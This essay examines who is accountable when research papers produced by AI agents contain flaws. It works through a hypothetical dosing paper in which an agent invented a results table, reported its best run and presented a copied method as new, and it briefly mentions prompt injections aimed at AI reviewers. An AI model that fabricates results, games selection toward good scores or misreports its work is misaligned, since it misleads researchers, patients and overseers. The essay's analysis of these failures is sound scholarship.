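*Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (Hosseini, Murad and Resnik, 2026) suggests that research teams consider appointing an "AI guarantor" to oversee the AI-assisted parts of a project and take responsibility for their integrity. Readers would then know whom to ask, but they would learn little about the work from the appointment itself. In the dosing case, the principal investigator would have been an obvious choice and could have signed as guarantor without opening the log.

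### Recording what people checked

A separate group, supported by COPE and publishers, is drafting a "Vancouver Standard" for disclosing AI use in research articles. It comes closer than the other proposals to distinguishing overseeing the work from merely signing it. Weaver, Perkins and Seghers (2026) rank claims of accountability by strength in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research*, their slides for the World Conference on Research Integrity in May 2026. The weakest claim is that a person accepts responsibility. Stronger claims are that the person inspected the output, checked the process and evidence behind it, or reproduced or cross-checked the result. They suggest that a disclosure might cover what the AI did, what people checked, and what nobody could check.

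The wording of such a statement matters a good deal. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), a consultation paper for the same project, gives several samples. In a generic one, the authors state that they reviewed and edited everything the AI produced. In more descriptive ones, a named author states that they reran all the analyses and validated the results against the raw data, or that they compared every cited study with the original publication. The postdoc might have signed the generic version in good conscience after skimming the draft, but signing a descriptive one would have meant telling a specific lie that anyone with the log and the data could expose.

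The project has not decided whether to require a general statement of responsibility or a description of the checks. Some of the researchers it consulted consider the general statement box-ticking, because authors already accept responsibility when they submit. Others consider describing the checks too much work. The group will be refining its draft until early 2027, according to the timetable in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026).

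The complaint about work is only partly convincing. Most of the effort lies in the checking, since someone who has rerun an analysis can describe it in two sentences. ICMJE already expects authors to review AI output carefully. A descriptive statement also makes omissions easier to see. For the dosing paper, a truthful statement would have shown that nobody had rerun the analysis or looked for an earlier source of the method.

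## What must the corresponding author and co-authors answer for?

Under publishing rules, every author is responsible for a paper's content, and the corresponding author's extra duties are mostly clerical. The principal investigator signed the dosing paper as corresponding author, but the postdoc and the colleague who corrected the language are also responsible for its content.

### Letters, forms and availability

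Under ICMJE's recommendations, the corresponding author is primarily responsible for communicating with the journal. Before publication, this means replying to editors promptly and making sure the paperwork is complete, including the authorship details, ethics approval, trial registration and each author's declaration of interests. Co-authors may take over some of these tasks. After publication, the corresponding author should be available to respond to criticism and to provide data or other information if the journal asks.

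A corresponding author could do all of this well without checking a single result. ICMJE also advises editors to send copies of correspondence to all the listed authors, so the corresponding author does not have sole control of it. A co-author who has received a reader's complaint this way can hardly claim later not to have known about it.

The belief that the corresponding author alone answers for the content probably arose because the head of the laboratory customarily takes that role in many fields. That person usually also approved the project, hired the staff and has the best-known name on the paper. Those are good reasons to expect more from the head of a laboratory, but they would apply equally if a postdoc had dealt with the journal.

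### What every author promises

ICMJE's fourth criterion makes co-authors accountable for the whole work. They may rely on colleagues whose work they have reason to trust, and need not guarantee that every number is right, but they must insist on an answer once a doubt arises.

Some medical journals also ask for a guarantor, a named person who vouches for the integrity of the whole paper. *The BMJ*, for example, expects the guarantor to accept full responsibility for the study, to have had access to the data and to have controlled the decision to publish. People who call the corresponding author responsible for a paper often have something like a guarantor in mind. One person frequently fills both roles, but a junior author could handle the correspondence without the access to data or the power to stop publication that a guarantor needs. Naming a guarantor doesn't release the other authors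 from their own duty.

### A one-year ban from arXiv

Journals are slow to enforce any of this. A study in *The Lancet* in May 2026 searched 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 2,810 that contained invented references. According to 李 and 梅, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of them by the time the study appeared.

The preprint server arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, has a harsher rule. Each author takes full responsibility for everything in a paper, however the authors produced it. On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced on X what happens to authors who ignore this rule.

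The penalty applies if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model wrote. Dietterich (2026) gave as examples a hallucinated reference (a citation to a work that does not exist), a leftover chatbot remark such as an offer to revise a summary, and an instruction to replace the illustrative figures in a table with real ones. Dietterich argued that after finding such evidence, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

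Detection software flags some suspicious papers before they appear on arXiv, and readers can file complaints about papers already posted. If moderators find the evidence, a section chair must confirm it before arXiv imposes the penalty, and the author can appeal, according to The Next Web (2026). The penalty is a one-year ban on submitting to arXiv.

Accounts differ on what happens after that year. Dietterich announced that a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept each later paper before arXiv will post it, and he gave no end date. But Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) in July that a suspended author may apply for reinstatement, that arXiv imposes the peer-review condition in some cases, depending on the offence, and that it typically lifts the condition after three accepted papers. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that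 Dietterich announced the penalty in a thread on X rather than on a formal arXiv page, so authors have had to learn some of the details from interviews.

The ban can apply to every listed author. Sigurðsson said that arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be on the paper. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posted a paper without permission, arXiv would leave it to the group to find and punish that person, though it might also suspend them.

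This goes well beyond what ICMJE expects of a co-author. A co-author who trusted a careful colleague, and who demanded an investigation as soon as a reader found a false reference, would have followed ICMJE's recommendations. But arXiv could still ban them for a year, because the offence was complete when the paper was submitted.

### Losing the paper at a conference

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where the usual penalty is rejection of the paper. In final checks for its 2026 meeting, ACL, the leading conference on computational linguistics, found more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent works. Software flagged the doubtful references, and senior organisers confirmed each one by hand. ACL rejected these papers and later decided that they must go through the normal resubmission process, so the authors lost a publication and some months but could submit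 the same work again.

The handbook of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, makes authors responsible for all text, figures and references, and treats hallucinated citations as a breach of its code of conduct. Penalties such as revoking a paper's publication or informing the author's university appear in a separate code of ethics, so an author cannot easily tell what the penalty for a hallucinated citation would be.

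In the statistics blog post *machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) reports that an independent analysis found at least 53 papers with a hallucinated reference among those accepted for NeurIPS 2025. Jessica asks whether organisers should retract such papers or let the authors correct them, and what one false reference reveals about the rest of a paper. Dietterich's answer to the last question is too strong if taken literally, because a sound experiment can have a badly made bibliography. It is more reasonable as a judgment about the authors, since readers cannot know which other parts they failed to check.

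Conferences have also accepted that a penalty may hit people who did nothing wrong. Under the *Peer-review Ethics* of ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, organisers may reject every submission by an author whose paper contains a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate an AI reviewer), whether or not all the authors knew about it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Shah, Gorman and Kamath, 2026) reports that ICML also rejected 497 papers in 2026 because authors on them had broken rules on using language models when reviewing other papers. Many of those papers presumably had co-authors who had kept the rules.

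Before publication, ICML requires the submitting author to make sure that every co-author has seen and approved the final version. It also requires an author who discovers a significant error to promptly tell the organisers and correct or withdraw the paper. This second duty begins only when the author discovers the error, so an author who never looks for errors never incurs it.

### Is the arXiv rule workable, and is it fair?

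In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, welcomes the aim of arXiv's ban but doubts that the server can apply it. Researchers estimate that thousands of manuscripts with hallucinated references will reach arXiv every year, and staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. Even 3,000 cases a year would mean about eight a day. arXiv relies on volunteer moderators and received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026. If it punishes only a few offenders to save work, Richardson argues, the others have little reason to stop.

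Sigurðsson replied, as quoted by Economist Writing Every Day (2026), that the additional penalties exist largely to stop newcomers and bad actors from repeatedly submitting terrible papers. To do that, arXiv doesn't need to catch every false reference, because someone who submits constantly gives the moderators many chances. But Richardson's point still holds for an ordinary researcher who posts a few papers a year and may well escape notice.

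Others worry that arXiv will enforce its rule unevenly. Minas Karamanis, commenting on a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons (2026), predicts that arXiv will email a famous professor who submits something sloppy and offer a second chance, but will ban a postdoc from a less well-connected institution. The blog's author agrees that enforcement will be uneven, but replies that the rule concerns blunders such as leftover chatbot remarks, which people are unlikely to produce by accident unless they paste text straight from a model. Karamanis answers that many researchers already let a coding agent write directly into their papers. Dietterich, replying to a similar complaint on X, concedes that both the moderators and the detection software might be biased and invites researchers to study the problem.

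The high standard of proof protects honest authors whose prose resembles a chatbot's, but it gives less protection against unequal scrutiny. If moderators check papers from unknown institutions more closely, they will find more real violations there, and each ban will look justified.

Several academics objected on behalf of co-authors. Wilkins (2026), in *Academics in Meltdown Now That They’re Responsible for AI Hallucinations*, quotes James Miller, an economist at Smith College, who asks what happens when an author cannot verify a citation because it is in a foreign language or covers technical material that only a colleague understands. This is a fair objection to holding every author responsible for everything, but a weak objection to the ban itself. Miller's author may be unable to judge whether a Japanese chemistry paper supports a claim, but can find out whether the paper exists. Free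 software now compares reference lists with public databases. When Tay ran one such program on 100 references from two academic search services, it matched 93 and flagged seven, all of which proved to be real works with faulty records. A co-author would therefore only have to look up a few doubtful entries by hand.

A co-author also cannot check a paper without knowing that it exists. On X, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked whether he would be banned if a stranger put his name on a worthless paper. On Sigurðsson's account, he would not in principle share responsibility for it, because joint responsibility requires consent. arXiv would generally report the stranger to their institution. It has already had several cases in which someone listed a whole collaboration without telling its members. Another reply to Dietterich suggested that arXiv ask co-authors to confirm their consent, which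 would prevent most such disputes.

The length of the penalty drew the angriest replies. Luca Ambrogioni, who works on AI at the Donders Institute in the Netherlands, told Dietterich that it was absurd to punish one moment of sloppiness permanently. The blog Economist Writing Every Day wrote that requiring peer review first amounts to a lifelong ban on posting preprints to arXiv, because a preprint is by definition a paper that has not yet passed peer review. That was a reasonable reading of the announcement in May. If arXiv follows the practice Sigurðsson described in July, most offenders will be able to post preprints again after three accepted papers, though that could still take a doctoral student several years.

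### Who paid for three retractions

李 and 梅 describe three recent papers containing references that AI had invented and nobody had checked. The consequences differed greatly for the people involved.

The journal retracted the Hong Kong fertility paper about two months after publication. The doctoral student who had used the AI faced disciplinary proceedings, and the professor who was corresponding author lost two university posts over references that someone else had generated. He lost them partly because he was also a senior faculty member with duties in research administration, and it is hard to keep someone in that position after such a lapse.

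The *PNAS* commentary, by two authors from Ariel University and Tel Aviv University in Israel, stood for nine months before the journal retracted it on 6 July 2026. Besides the references that Copilot had garbled, it contained an AI-generated figure, which *PNAS* forbids unless the software is itself the subject of the study. The only reported penalty was the retraction, which applied equally to both authors, whichever of them had used the tool.

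In the remaining case, the sole author was an American high-school student who had used AI to find and understand sources without verifying them. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted the paper, which argued that biased algorithms worsen inequality in health care, on 28 May 2026. The journal also reported signs that someone had manipulated the peer review, but declined to give details. Again, the only reported penalty was the retraction. A journal can do little more to penalize an author, and the student had no academic post to lose.

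### The Baltimore case

A senior author can also face consequences for what happens after publication. In 1986 the Nobel Prize-winning biologist David Baltimore, Thereza Imanishi-Kari and four others published a paper on the immune system of genetically altered mice. Margot O'Toole, a postdoc in Imanishi-Kari's lab, could not repeat one of the results and found pages in a lab notebook that seemed to contradict the paper.

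Baltimore had not done the disputed experiments, and nobody accused him of inventing data. But he dismissed the need for a correction and defended Imanishi-Kari publicly, including before a US congressional committee. In a draft report leaked in 1991, federal investigators concluded that she had fabricated data and criticised Baltimore for defending the paper. He asked for a retraction and apologised to O'Toole. That December he resigned as president of Rockefeller University, about 18 months after taking office.

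A federal appeals panel cleared Imanishi-Kari of all charges in 1996, after Baltimore had already lost his presidency over fraud allegations that the government never proved. Because she was cleared, distrust of colleagues seems to me the wrong lesson to draw from the case, though people sometimes draw it.

 Co-authors have to trust one another. What hurt Baltimore was that he vouched for the work before anyone had properly examined the notebooks.

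### The dosing paper

Suppose a doctor writes to the journal to ask how the authors calculated the main table. The editor forwards the question to the principal investigator and copies in the other two authors. Until now, the principal investigator may have performed every special duty of a corresponding author, since the forms were complete and the editor got prompt replies. But the principal investigator failed as an author by approving the paper without examining it.

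The letter changes what the principal investigator has to do. Someone must now answer the doctor and supply the data if the journal asks. An hour reading the run log should show that no code produced the table. If the principal investigator then requests a retraction, the outcome may resemble the one in Hong Kong. Vouching for the postdoc without opening the log would repeat Baltimore's error with less excuse, because a log is much easier to search than disputed paper notebooks.

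Under ICMJE's fourth criterion, the third author must also make sure that someone investigates the table, and cannot simply reply that the language was fine. This author could avoid that duty only by saying that correcting the language never justified authorship, which is true but means admitting they took undeserved credit.

If the three had also posted the paper on arXiv, a single hallucinated reference could have gotten each of them banned for a year. None of the paper's actual faults would have done so. The headline figure came from a real run, and the copied method can't be detected from the text. The invented table comes closest to one of Dietterich's examples, but his example includes a note asking the author to insert the real numbers. An agent that leaves out the note produces a table that is just as false but gives a moderator no evidence of it. The Next Web expects the rule to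 miss fabricated data and plausible but incorrect claims. Data & Society's account of arXiv's moderation describes AI-written papers that looked reasonable paragraph by paragraph, with problems that appeared only when someone followed the argument.

Visible traces will probably become rarer. The Brisbane agent already checks its references against a registry, and Tay found that academic search tools almost never invent a source, though they may cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. The 4 gravitons blogger would like arXiv to link every citation to a real paper automatically, which would make hallucinated references nearly impossible. This would improve the literature but remove the moderators' best sign that nobody had read a manuscript.

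arXiv's limit of two new submissions a month per author might have done more to restrain the postdoc, since posting all 30 manuscripts from one account would have taken 15 months.

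## When is a flaw in an agent's paper research misconduct?

A journal can retract the dosing paper without finding that the people who signed it committed misconduct. Their university or a funding agency makes that finding, and in the United States it can lead to a researcher losing access to federal grants. Federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Negligence, the failure to take the care a reasonable person would take, is not enough. Careless supervision of an agent will therefore often fall short of misconduct, even when the paper is seriously flawed.

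### What the university has to prove

The postdoc's laboratory has federal health funding, so its university must apply 42 CFR Part 93, the regulation on misconduct in research supported by the Public Health Service (PHS). The PHS includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees how institutions handle misconduct allegations. The government revised the regulation in 2024, and ORI (2025) told institutions to comply with the new version from 1 January 2026. That version would govern any allegation the university now receives about the dosing paper.

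A finding of misconduct requires all of the following:

- fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing or reviewing research, or in reporting its results;
- a significant departure from the accepted practices of the relevant research community;
- a person who acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly;
- proof by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the allegation is more likely true than not.

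Honest errors and differences of opinion do not count as misconduct.

Each of the dosing paper's three faults could meet the opening requirement. Fabrication means making up data or results, and no analysis produced the main table. Falsification includes omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research, which arguably describes picking a headline figure from 20 runs without mentioning the other 19. Plagiarism covers ideas and methods as well as wording, so the copied method counts. The consultancy Ankura points out in *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance* (2026) that authorship disputes do not count, so the lack of a properly qualified author is a matter for the journal and the university's own policies.

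The agent made up the table, but that does not excuse its users, because the regulation covers people who report false results as well as those who produce them. The US National Science Foundation's definition of misconduct more explicitly includes acts that a person commits through other people or through tools, including AI. NIH (2026), in a notice written with ORI staff, also warns researchers that papers generated entirely by AI tools, "including agents", may contain incorrect, misleading or copied information.

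Accepted practice means the professional codes and norms of the researchers and institutions that seek PHS funding, so a machine-learning researcher's habit of reporting only the best run would be a weak defence for a paper on drug doses. ORI says funding agencies' policies can also inform what counts as accepted practice, and NIH tells researchers in its notice to confirm that AI output is accurate. Publishing a table that nobody had traced to an analysis falls far short of that advice.

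A researcher who claims honest error has to prove it, again by a preponderance of the evidence. Even if the researcher fails to do so, the university must still prove that he or she was at least reckless. Much of the argument over the dosing paper would therefore concern what each person knew.

### Recklessness requires a known risk

The 2005 regulation left the three states of mind undefined. Under the new one, people act intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, and knowingly if they are aware of it. They act recklessly if they do or report research with "indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Under ORI's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026), which is not legally binding, evidence of recklessness must show that the person carried out, proposed, reviewed or reported the research, knew of the risk, and was indifferent to it.

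ORI also says that a university can't infer recklessness merely from a departure from accepted practice, and that a person who should have taken more care wasn't reckless unless they knew of the risk "under the particular circumstances". A supervisor who honestly assumed that an agent's table came from its code, and never thought to check, was negligent but not reckless.

A 2018 decision gives some idea of how much a researcher has to know for a flaw to count as misconduct. *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* (Spector-Bagdady, 2025) recounts *ORI v. Kreipke*, a case about false material in a scientist's grant applications, articles and posters. Kreipke may not have put the material there himself, but an administrative law judge, who hears challenges to a federal agency's decisions, still held him reckless. Kreipke had known when he joined the laboratory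 that it was disorganised and kept poor records, so he could not "simply assume" that what went into his publications was reliable.

That judge defined recklessness as acting without proper caution despite a known risk. The new regulation requires indifference instead, and Spector-Bagdady thinks it remains to be seen whether the change will matter. It could matter quite a lot for agents, because an operator who knows that an agent may invent results and checks two numbers out of 50 has probably not been properly cautious but is harder to call indifferent.

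Agents also complicate the evidence of intent. ORI suggests that investigators look for falsifications that all support one hypothesis, or for a pattern that could not have arisen without someone's knowledge. Those inferences are sensible for a person working alone, but an agent whose selection step can see the test scores, like The AI Scientist v2, can produce a series of errors that make the results look better without any human wanting them. Investigators therefore need evidence about the person, such as emails, successive drafts and the instructions given to the agent. If the agent had reported that the table held placeholder values and the postdoc had submitted it anyway, the postdoc would have committed misconduct knowingly.

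### What each of the three knew

The postdoc ran the agent and submitted the paper, so the university could easily prove that the postdoc performed and reported the research. The other 29 manuscripts might provide evidence that the postdoc knew of the risk. If the postdoc had noticed numbers with no source in one of them and fixed it by hand, skimming the next manuscript would look a lot like indifference. Without such an incident, the university would have to rely on training records, messages to colleagues or warnings the agent had displayed.

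If the postdoc told the agent to report its best result, the selection was deliberate, and the dispute would be over whether it was falsification. It is hardest to blame anyone for the copied method, because many researchers know that AI systems invent references, but far fewer know that they present published methods under new names.

The principal investigator also reported the results by approving the paper as an author. The comparison with Kreipke is close if the principal investigator knew that an agent was producing ten manuscripts a month and that nobody opened the logs. It is much weaker if the principal investigator believed that the postdoc had done the analysis in the usual way, or had asked whether someone had checked the numbers and was falsely told yes. A misconduct finding seems likely only if there is proof that the principal investigator knew how the manuscripts were being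 produced.

The third author corrected the language and apparently did not know that the table might be invented. Approving the paper may count as reporting its results, but a co-author who did not know of the risk was not reckless. The federal rule is much more lenient than arXiv's toward such a co-author.

### Is an operator better off not knowing?

Suppose two postdocs submit the same invented table after the same quick skim. One had read how often agents' papers failed the integrity check in Lee and colleagues' test, so she knew of the risk and might be reckless. The other had read only the vendor's advertising and was merely careless. On its face, the rule therefore penalises people for learning how agents fail.

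One reply is that nobody can plausibly claim ignorance now. Invented references have been in the news for years, and NIH has publicly warned about papers written by agents. A university can infer what someone knew from their training, field and experience, even without a confession. A committee would be right to doubt a laboratory head who claimed never to have heard that AI systems make things up.

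This reply is only partly right, because ORI asks whether the risk was known in the particular circumstances. A researcher may know that a chatbot can invent a reference without knowing that a commercial research agent can fill a results table with numbers that no code produced. The NIH notice narrows this gap, but it mentions "incorrect, misleading, or copied information" only in general terms, and the university would still need grounds to believe that the researcher had read it or learned the same thing elsewhere. Ignorance is therefore a fairly good excuse for obscure faults but a poor one for familiar ones. Operators who have watched their own agent fabricate something are the most exposed to a finding of misconduct.

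That seems fair, since ignoring a danger you have seen is worse than overlooking one you haven't. Operators also have less reason to stay ignorant than it appears, because one who reads about the failures and then traces the main numbers to the code has not been indifferent to the risk. Knowing about the failures is dangerous only for an operator who does not intend to act on that knowledge. The troubling case is an operator who suspects a problem and avoids the log so as not to confirm it. ORI's guidance does not discuss deliberate ignorance, but a committee could reasonably decide that a suspicion strong enough to make the operator avoid the log was already knowledge of a risk.

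Universities could easily remove most of the uncertainty about what an operator knew. Before giving anyone access to a research agent, they could require the person to read and sign a page on its known failures. An operator who later skimmed a manuscript would find it hard to deny having known about those failures.

### Detectors, disclosure and invented references

ORI's guidance on generative AI, published on 14 August 2026, leaves the legal standard unchanged and explains how the existing definitions apply when someone has used AI. Committees may use AI-detection software to find leads but should not base a finding on its score alone. In the dosing case the score would be nearly useless, because everyone agrees that an agent wrote the paper and the question is whether its numbers are real. ORI also cautions that plagiarism software may miss copied material in AI-generated text, as Turnitin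 did in Gupta and Pruthi's study.

The University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, which summarises the guidance for its staff, explains that disclosing the use of AI can support a researcher's defence, but that a disclosed use may still be evidence of misconduct if it departs from accepted practice. Hiding or inaccurately describing the use of AI to generate or process data may itself be evidence of fabrication or falsification. If an AI tool alters research data, the researcher has to prove that this was an honest error. Stating that an agent had performed the analysis would have helped the postdoc show good faith, but the table would still have been invented.

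ORI has made two slightly different statements about hallucinated references. In a May notice written with NIH, its staff warned that presenting non-existent references as real "could constitute data fabrication". Under ORI's narrower August guidance, fabrication concerns data or results, so an invented reference will often fall outside the definition, though it may count in a literature review, where the references are the data. The two hedged statements can be reconciled, but a researcher who had read only the notice would have overestimated the risk of a federal finding.

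The federal rule and arXiv's penalty therefore apply to very different faults. A false reference in an introduction can draw arXiv's penalty but usually won't lead to a federal finding of misconduct. The dosing paper's invented table is the clearest example of fabrication in the case, yet arXiv's moderators would probably miss it.

### An investigation without the log

A university that receives an allegation first assesses whether it warrants an inquiry. If it does, the inquiry determines whether the evidence justifies a full investigation. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' revised rule, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), the inquiry should take no more than 90 days, and the university must document its reasons if it takes longer. During an investigation, the university must transcribe its interviews and pursue all leads. It may also add people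 to the case without a separate inquiry for each, provided it notifies them and lets them respond, so a case that began with the postdoc could extend to the principal investigator.

Pursuing leads could be a large job, because the same agent and operator produced the other 29 manuscripts, and an invented table in one manuscript is a good reason to examine the rest. Once the university has finished, including any internal appeal, it sends its record to ORI, which can make its own finding. The government can then impose penalties on the researcher, and false statements in a grant application may separately lead to a false-claims suit.

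The university must also secure the relevant research records. Spector-Bagdady notes that laboratory notebooks were decisive in both the Kreipke case and that of Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Baltimore's co-author. A university can lock up notebooks, but an agent's run log may exist only on the vendor's servers. Ankura warns that AI records can also be scattered over personal devices, browser sessions and temporary chat histories, and be difficult to recover after a complaint. The regulation binds institutions that seek or receive PHS money, which a software vendor normally does not. Unless its contract with the vendor provides access, the university may have to ask the vendor for help or rely on whatever the postdoc can download.

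ORI has not specified which AI records researchers should keep. The University of Arizona tells its researchers to keep all chat logs, which is sensible, but those logs may not include the code and intermediate files that an agent creates in the background.

If the log is gone, the law helps the university only to a limited extent. Destroying records after learning of an allegation is evidence of misconduct, and so is claiming to have records and refusing to hand them over. Neither applies to a log that the vendor deleted on schedule before anyone complained. HHS lets institutions draw adverse inferences from other facts, but a committee might hesitate to punish someone for a company's retention policy. The university could still ask the postdoc to reproduce the table. Failing to do so would look bad, but it would show only that something was wrong, not what the postdoc had known. The missing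 log would also hurt an innocent operator, who might have used it to prove an honest error.

### Gross negligence in the Nordic countries

Sweden, Norway and Denmark set a lower bar for misconduct than the United States in one respect, because their laws cover gross negligence (a serious failure of care) as well as intentional acts. An investigator may therefore find someone guilty for missing what any competent researcher would have noticed, without proving that the person knew of the risk.

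In Sweden, the National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct decides misconduct cases instead of the university. It judges co-authors individually. In its *Decision regarding research misconduct* (2024), the board found four researchers guilty and cleared 16 others. In September 2026, it dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University. Critics had alleged that her recent book, *The AI Paradox*, contained hallucinated references and other signs of AI use. Dignum denied that the references were fabricated and blamed "ordinary editing mistakes", according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026).

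The dismissal does not mean that inventing references is allowed. Under Swedish law, a case can fail because the work is not research, because the faults are not fabrication, or because the author was not grossly negligent. The outcome alone is therefore weak evidence of how the board would treat an invented results table.

In March 2026, Norway's national commission, Granskingsutvalget, cleared a doctoral student and the student's supervisor of misconduct on appeal. They had published two articles containing six references to works that do not exist. Their university's committee had found both guilty and thought it clearly probable that AI had produced the references, though the student denied using it. Granskingsutvalget's *Uttalelse i klagesak* (2026; roughly, "Opinion in an appeal") did not settle how the errors had arisen. It held that the references, mostly in the introductions, had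 little bearing on the research. The student and supervisor had supplied real works to replace four of the six, and the corrections changed only one word of the text. The commission called the false references a breach of good citation practice, but closer to sloppiness than to inventing data.

Although that settled the case, the commission also discussed how much care each author owed. It read ICMJE's fourth criterion as imposing a strict duty of care on every author and making them jointly responsible for the whole paper unless they can document a different arrangement. It found the student negligent for failing to catch the references. In the companion opinion on the supervisor, Granskingsutvalget (2026) found "a certain degree" of negligence and held that a supervisor who is also a co-author must take more care than someone with only one of those roles. It also expects such a person to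 spot serious faults more readily than minor ones. In 2024 it had found a supervisor who was also a co-author grossly negligent for missing plagiarism.

The Danish board has ruled both ways. In May 2025 it found Hans Bonde, a former professor at the University of Copenhagen, guilty over a manuscript whose introduction contained ten fictitious AI-generated passages and references, including a work by one "John Doe". Bonde had withdrawn the manuscript after the journal's editor noticed, the University Post reports in *When does an AI error become research misconduct?*. The board gave weight to the number of fictitious items and to Bonde's experience. Bonde disputes the decision and has asked the board to reopen the case, supported by a legal opinion that background references are not "data". Thomas Riis, a law professor at the same university, disagrees with that opinion because the law's drafters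 wanted the word read broadly.

Three months earlier the board had cleared a group of researchers whose grant application contained invented references. It accepted that the references were fabrication but found no gross negligence, partly because the researchers had not written those sections themselves and had followed their institution's procedure for reviewing the application. Following the procedure is a good reason for leniency, but an agent's having written the text is a poor reason to excuse its operator, since an operator who wrote nothing would then have the best excuse.

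The two standards would probably lead to different results in the dosing case. The estimates below are for the invented table, on the assumption that the postdoc had seen no earlier fabrication.

| Person | US rule: a known risk and indifference to it | Nordic rules: gross negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | Uncertain; depends on proof of what the postdoc knew about the agent | Probably guilty, because the table is the paper's central result |
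| Principal investigator | Probably not guilty without proof that they knew nobody was checking | Quite possibly guilty, as head of the project and co-author |
| Third author | Not guilty | Probably negligent, but not grossly |

The Norwegian and US approaches differ most in how they treat the principal investigator. Under the Norwegian commission's reasoning, seniority and a supervisory role raise the standard of care, while under the US rule they matter mainly as evidence of what the person knew.

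### Standards that apply before anything goes wrong

Spector-Bagdady proposes setting standards in advance, which would avoid much of the argument over states of mind. The proposal draws on how US law treats doctors and researchers. A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show an injury. A university that accuses a researcher of misconduct must show a guilty state of mind, however much harm the paper did. But a scientist who experiments on people must follow fixed procedures, such as obtaining consent, and breaks the rules by skipping them even if nobody is hurt. Those procedures followed the 1972 exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers deceived Black men with syphilis and left them untreated.

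Spector-Bagdady wants a similar approach to generative AI in research. Researchers would have to meet standards agreed by the research community, whether or not anyone could prove fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The argument is that AI makes unintended errors both more common and harder to recognise afterwards. In one experiment, researchers used GPT-4 to generate a fake dataset comparing two kinds of eye surgery, and experts found it "seemingly authentic". Unintended errors also harm other scientists, who may spend months building on a false result while its authors keep the credit.

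This would suit the dosing case well. If the grant required the laboratory to keep the run log and record who had traced each number in the main table to the code, the university would have the log and could establish a breach in an afternoon, without reading anyone's emails. The laboratory could no longer plead ignorance of how agents fail, because its duty to check would not depend on knowing why checking mattered.

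NIH already uses rules of this kind for grant applications. It limits each principal investigator to six applications a year, partly because AI has increased the number submitted, and does not consider applications substantially developed by AI. It also bans peer reviewers from using generative AI for their critiques. None of these rules requires proof of fabrication. Extending this approach to the papers that grants fund would be a moderate step.

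The comparison with experiments on people is imperfect, though. Those rules often require advance approval because a participant can suffer a permanent injury. Most flawed papers do less damage, and a committee approving every use of AI would slow down much harmless work. Standards for agents could require only records and checks instead of approval, with closer scrutiny for work that may affect patients. They would also need to specify the results required, such as a number that traces to code, because a list of approved tools would be out of date within months.

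A harder objection is that researchers would be punished for skipping a required check even when their paper was sound. The penalty could be limited to completing the check before receiving more money, with a finding of misconduct reserved for people who knew of a risk and ignored it. Laboratories might also fill in the record without doing the work, so the university would have to inspect a few logs at random. Even if it were well enforced, a rule about tracing numbers would not have caught the copied method.

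## Can people harmed by the paper sue its authors or their university?

The start-up that lost money on the dosing paper and the patient who received the wrong dose can both sue, but the start-up would probably lose and the patient would have a difficult case. A retraction or a misconduct finding brings them no money. In the United States they would most naturally sue for negligence, which doesn't require proof that anyone knew the table was false. If the invented results helped the laboratory get a grant, the federal government may have a better claim than either.

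### Why most readers cannot sue for negligence

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove four things:

- duty: the defendant owed them a legal duty to take reasonable care;
- breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken;
- causation: the lack of care led to the harm;
- damage: the harm is of a kind for which the law awards money.

Breach would be fairly easy to prove in the dosing case, because a reasonable researcher who publishes a method for predicting drug doses would find out where the main table came from. A postdoc who had believed the vendor's advertising might escape a finding of misconduct, but that belief would not be a defense to negligence if a reasonable researcher would have checked anyway.

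Most readers who sued over a paper would fail to show that anyone behind it owed them a duty of care. Courts have seldom held that the people behind a publication owe that duty to everyone who might rely on it. A driver owes a duty to the other people on the road, who are few and close by, but a paper can reach anyone for decades.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against two people who had used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the book. The court held that a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of what it publishes unless it assumes that duty, for example by guaranteeing the contents. The judges added that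 the First Amendment also weighed against creating such a duty, because it would burden free speech.

That ruling protects the journal that published the dosing paper much better than it protects the paper's authors. The legal website Justia summarises the case as holding that an author may be liable for misrepresentations in a book, but the judges did not decide this, because the mushroom book's authors were not before them. They did say that a claim of fraud or intentional misrepresentation might have been stronger. The start-up could bring such a claim if, for example, the postdoc had known that the table held placeholder values.

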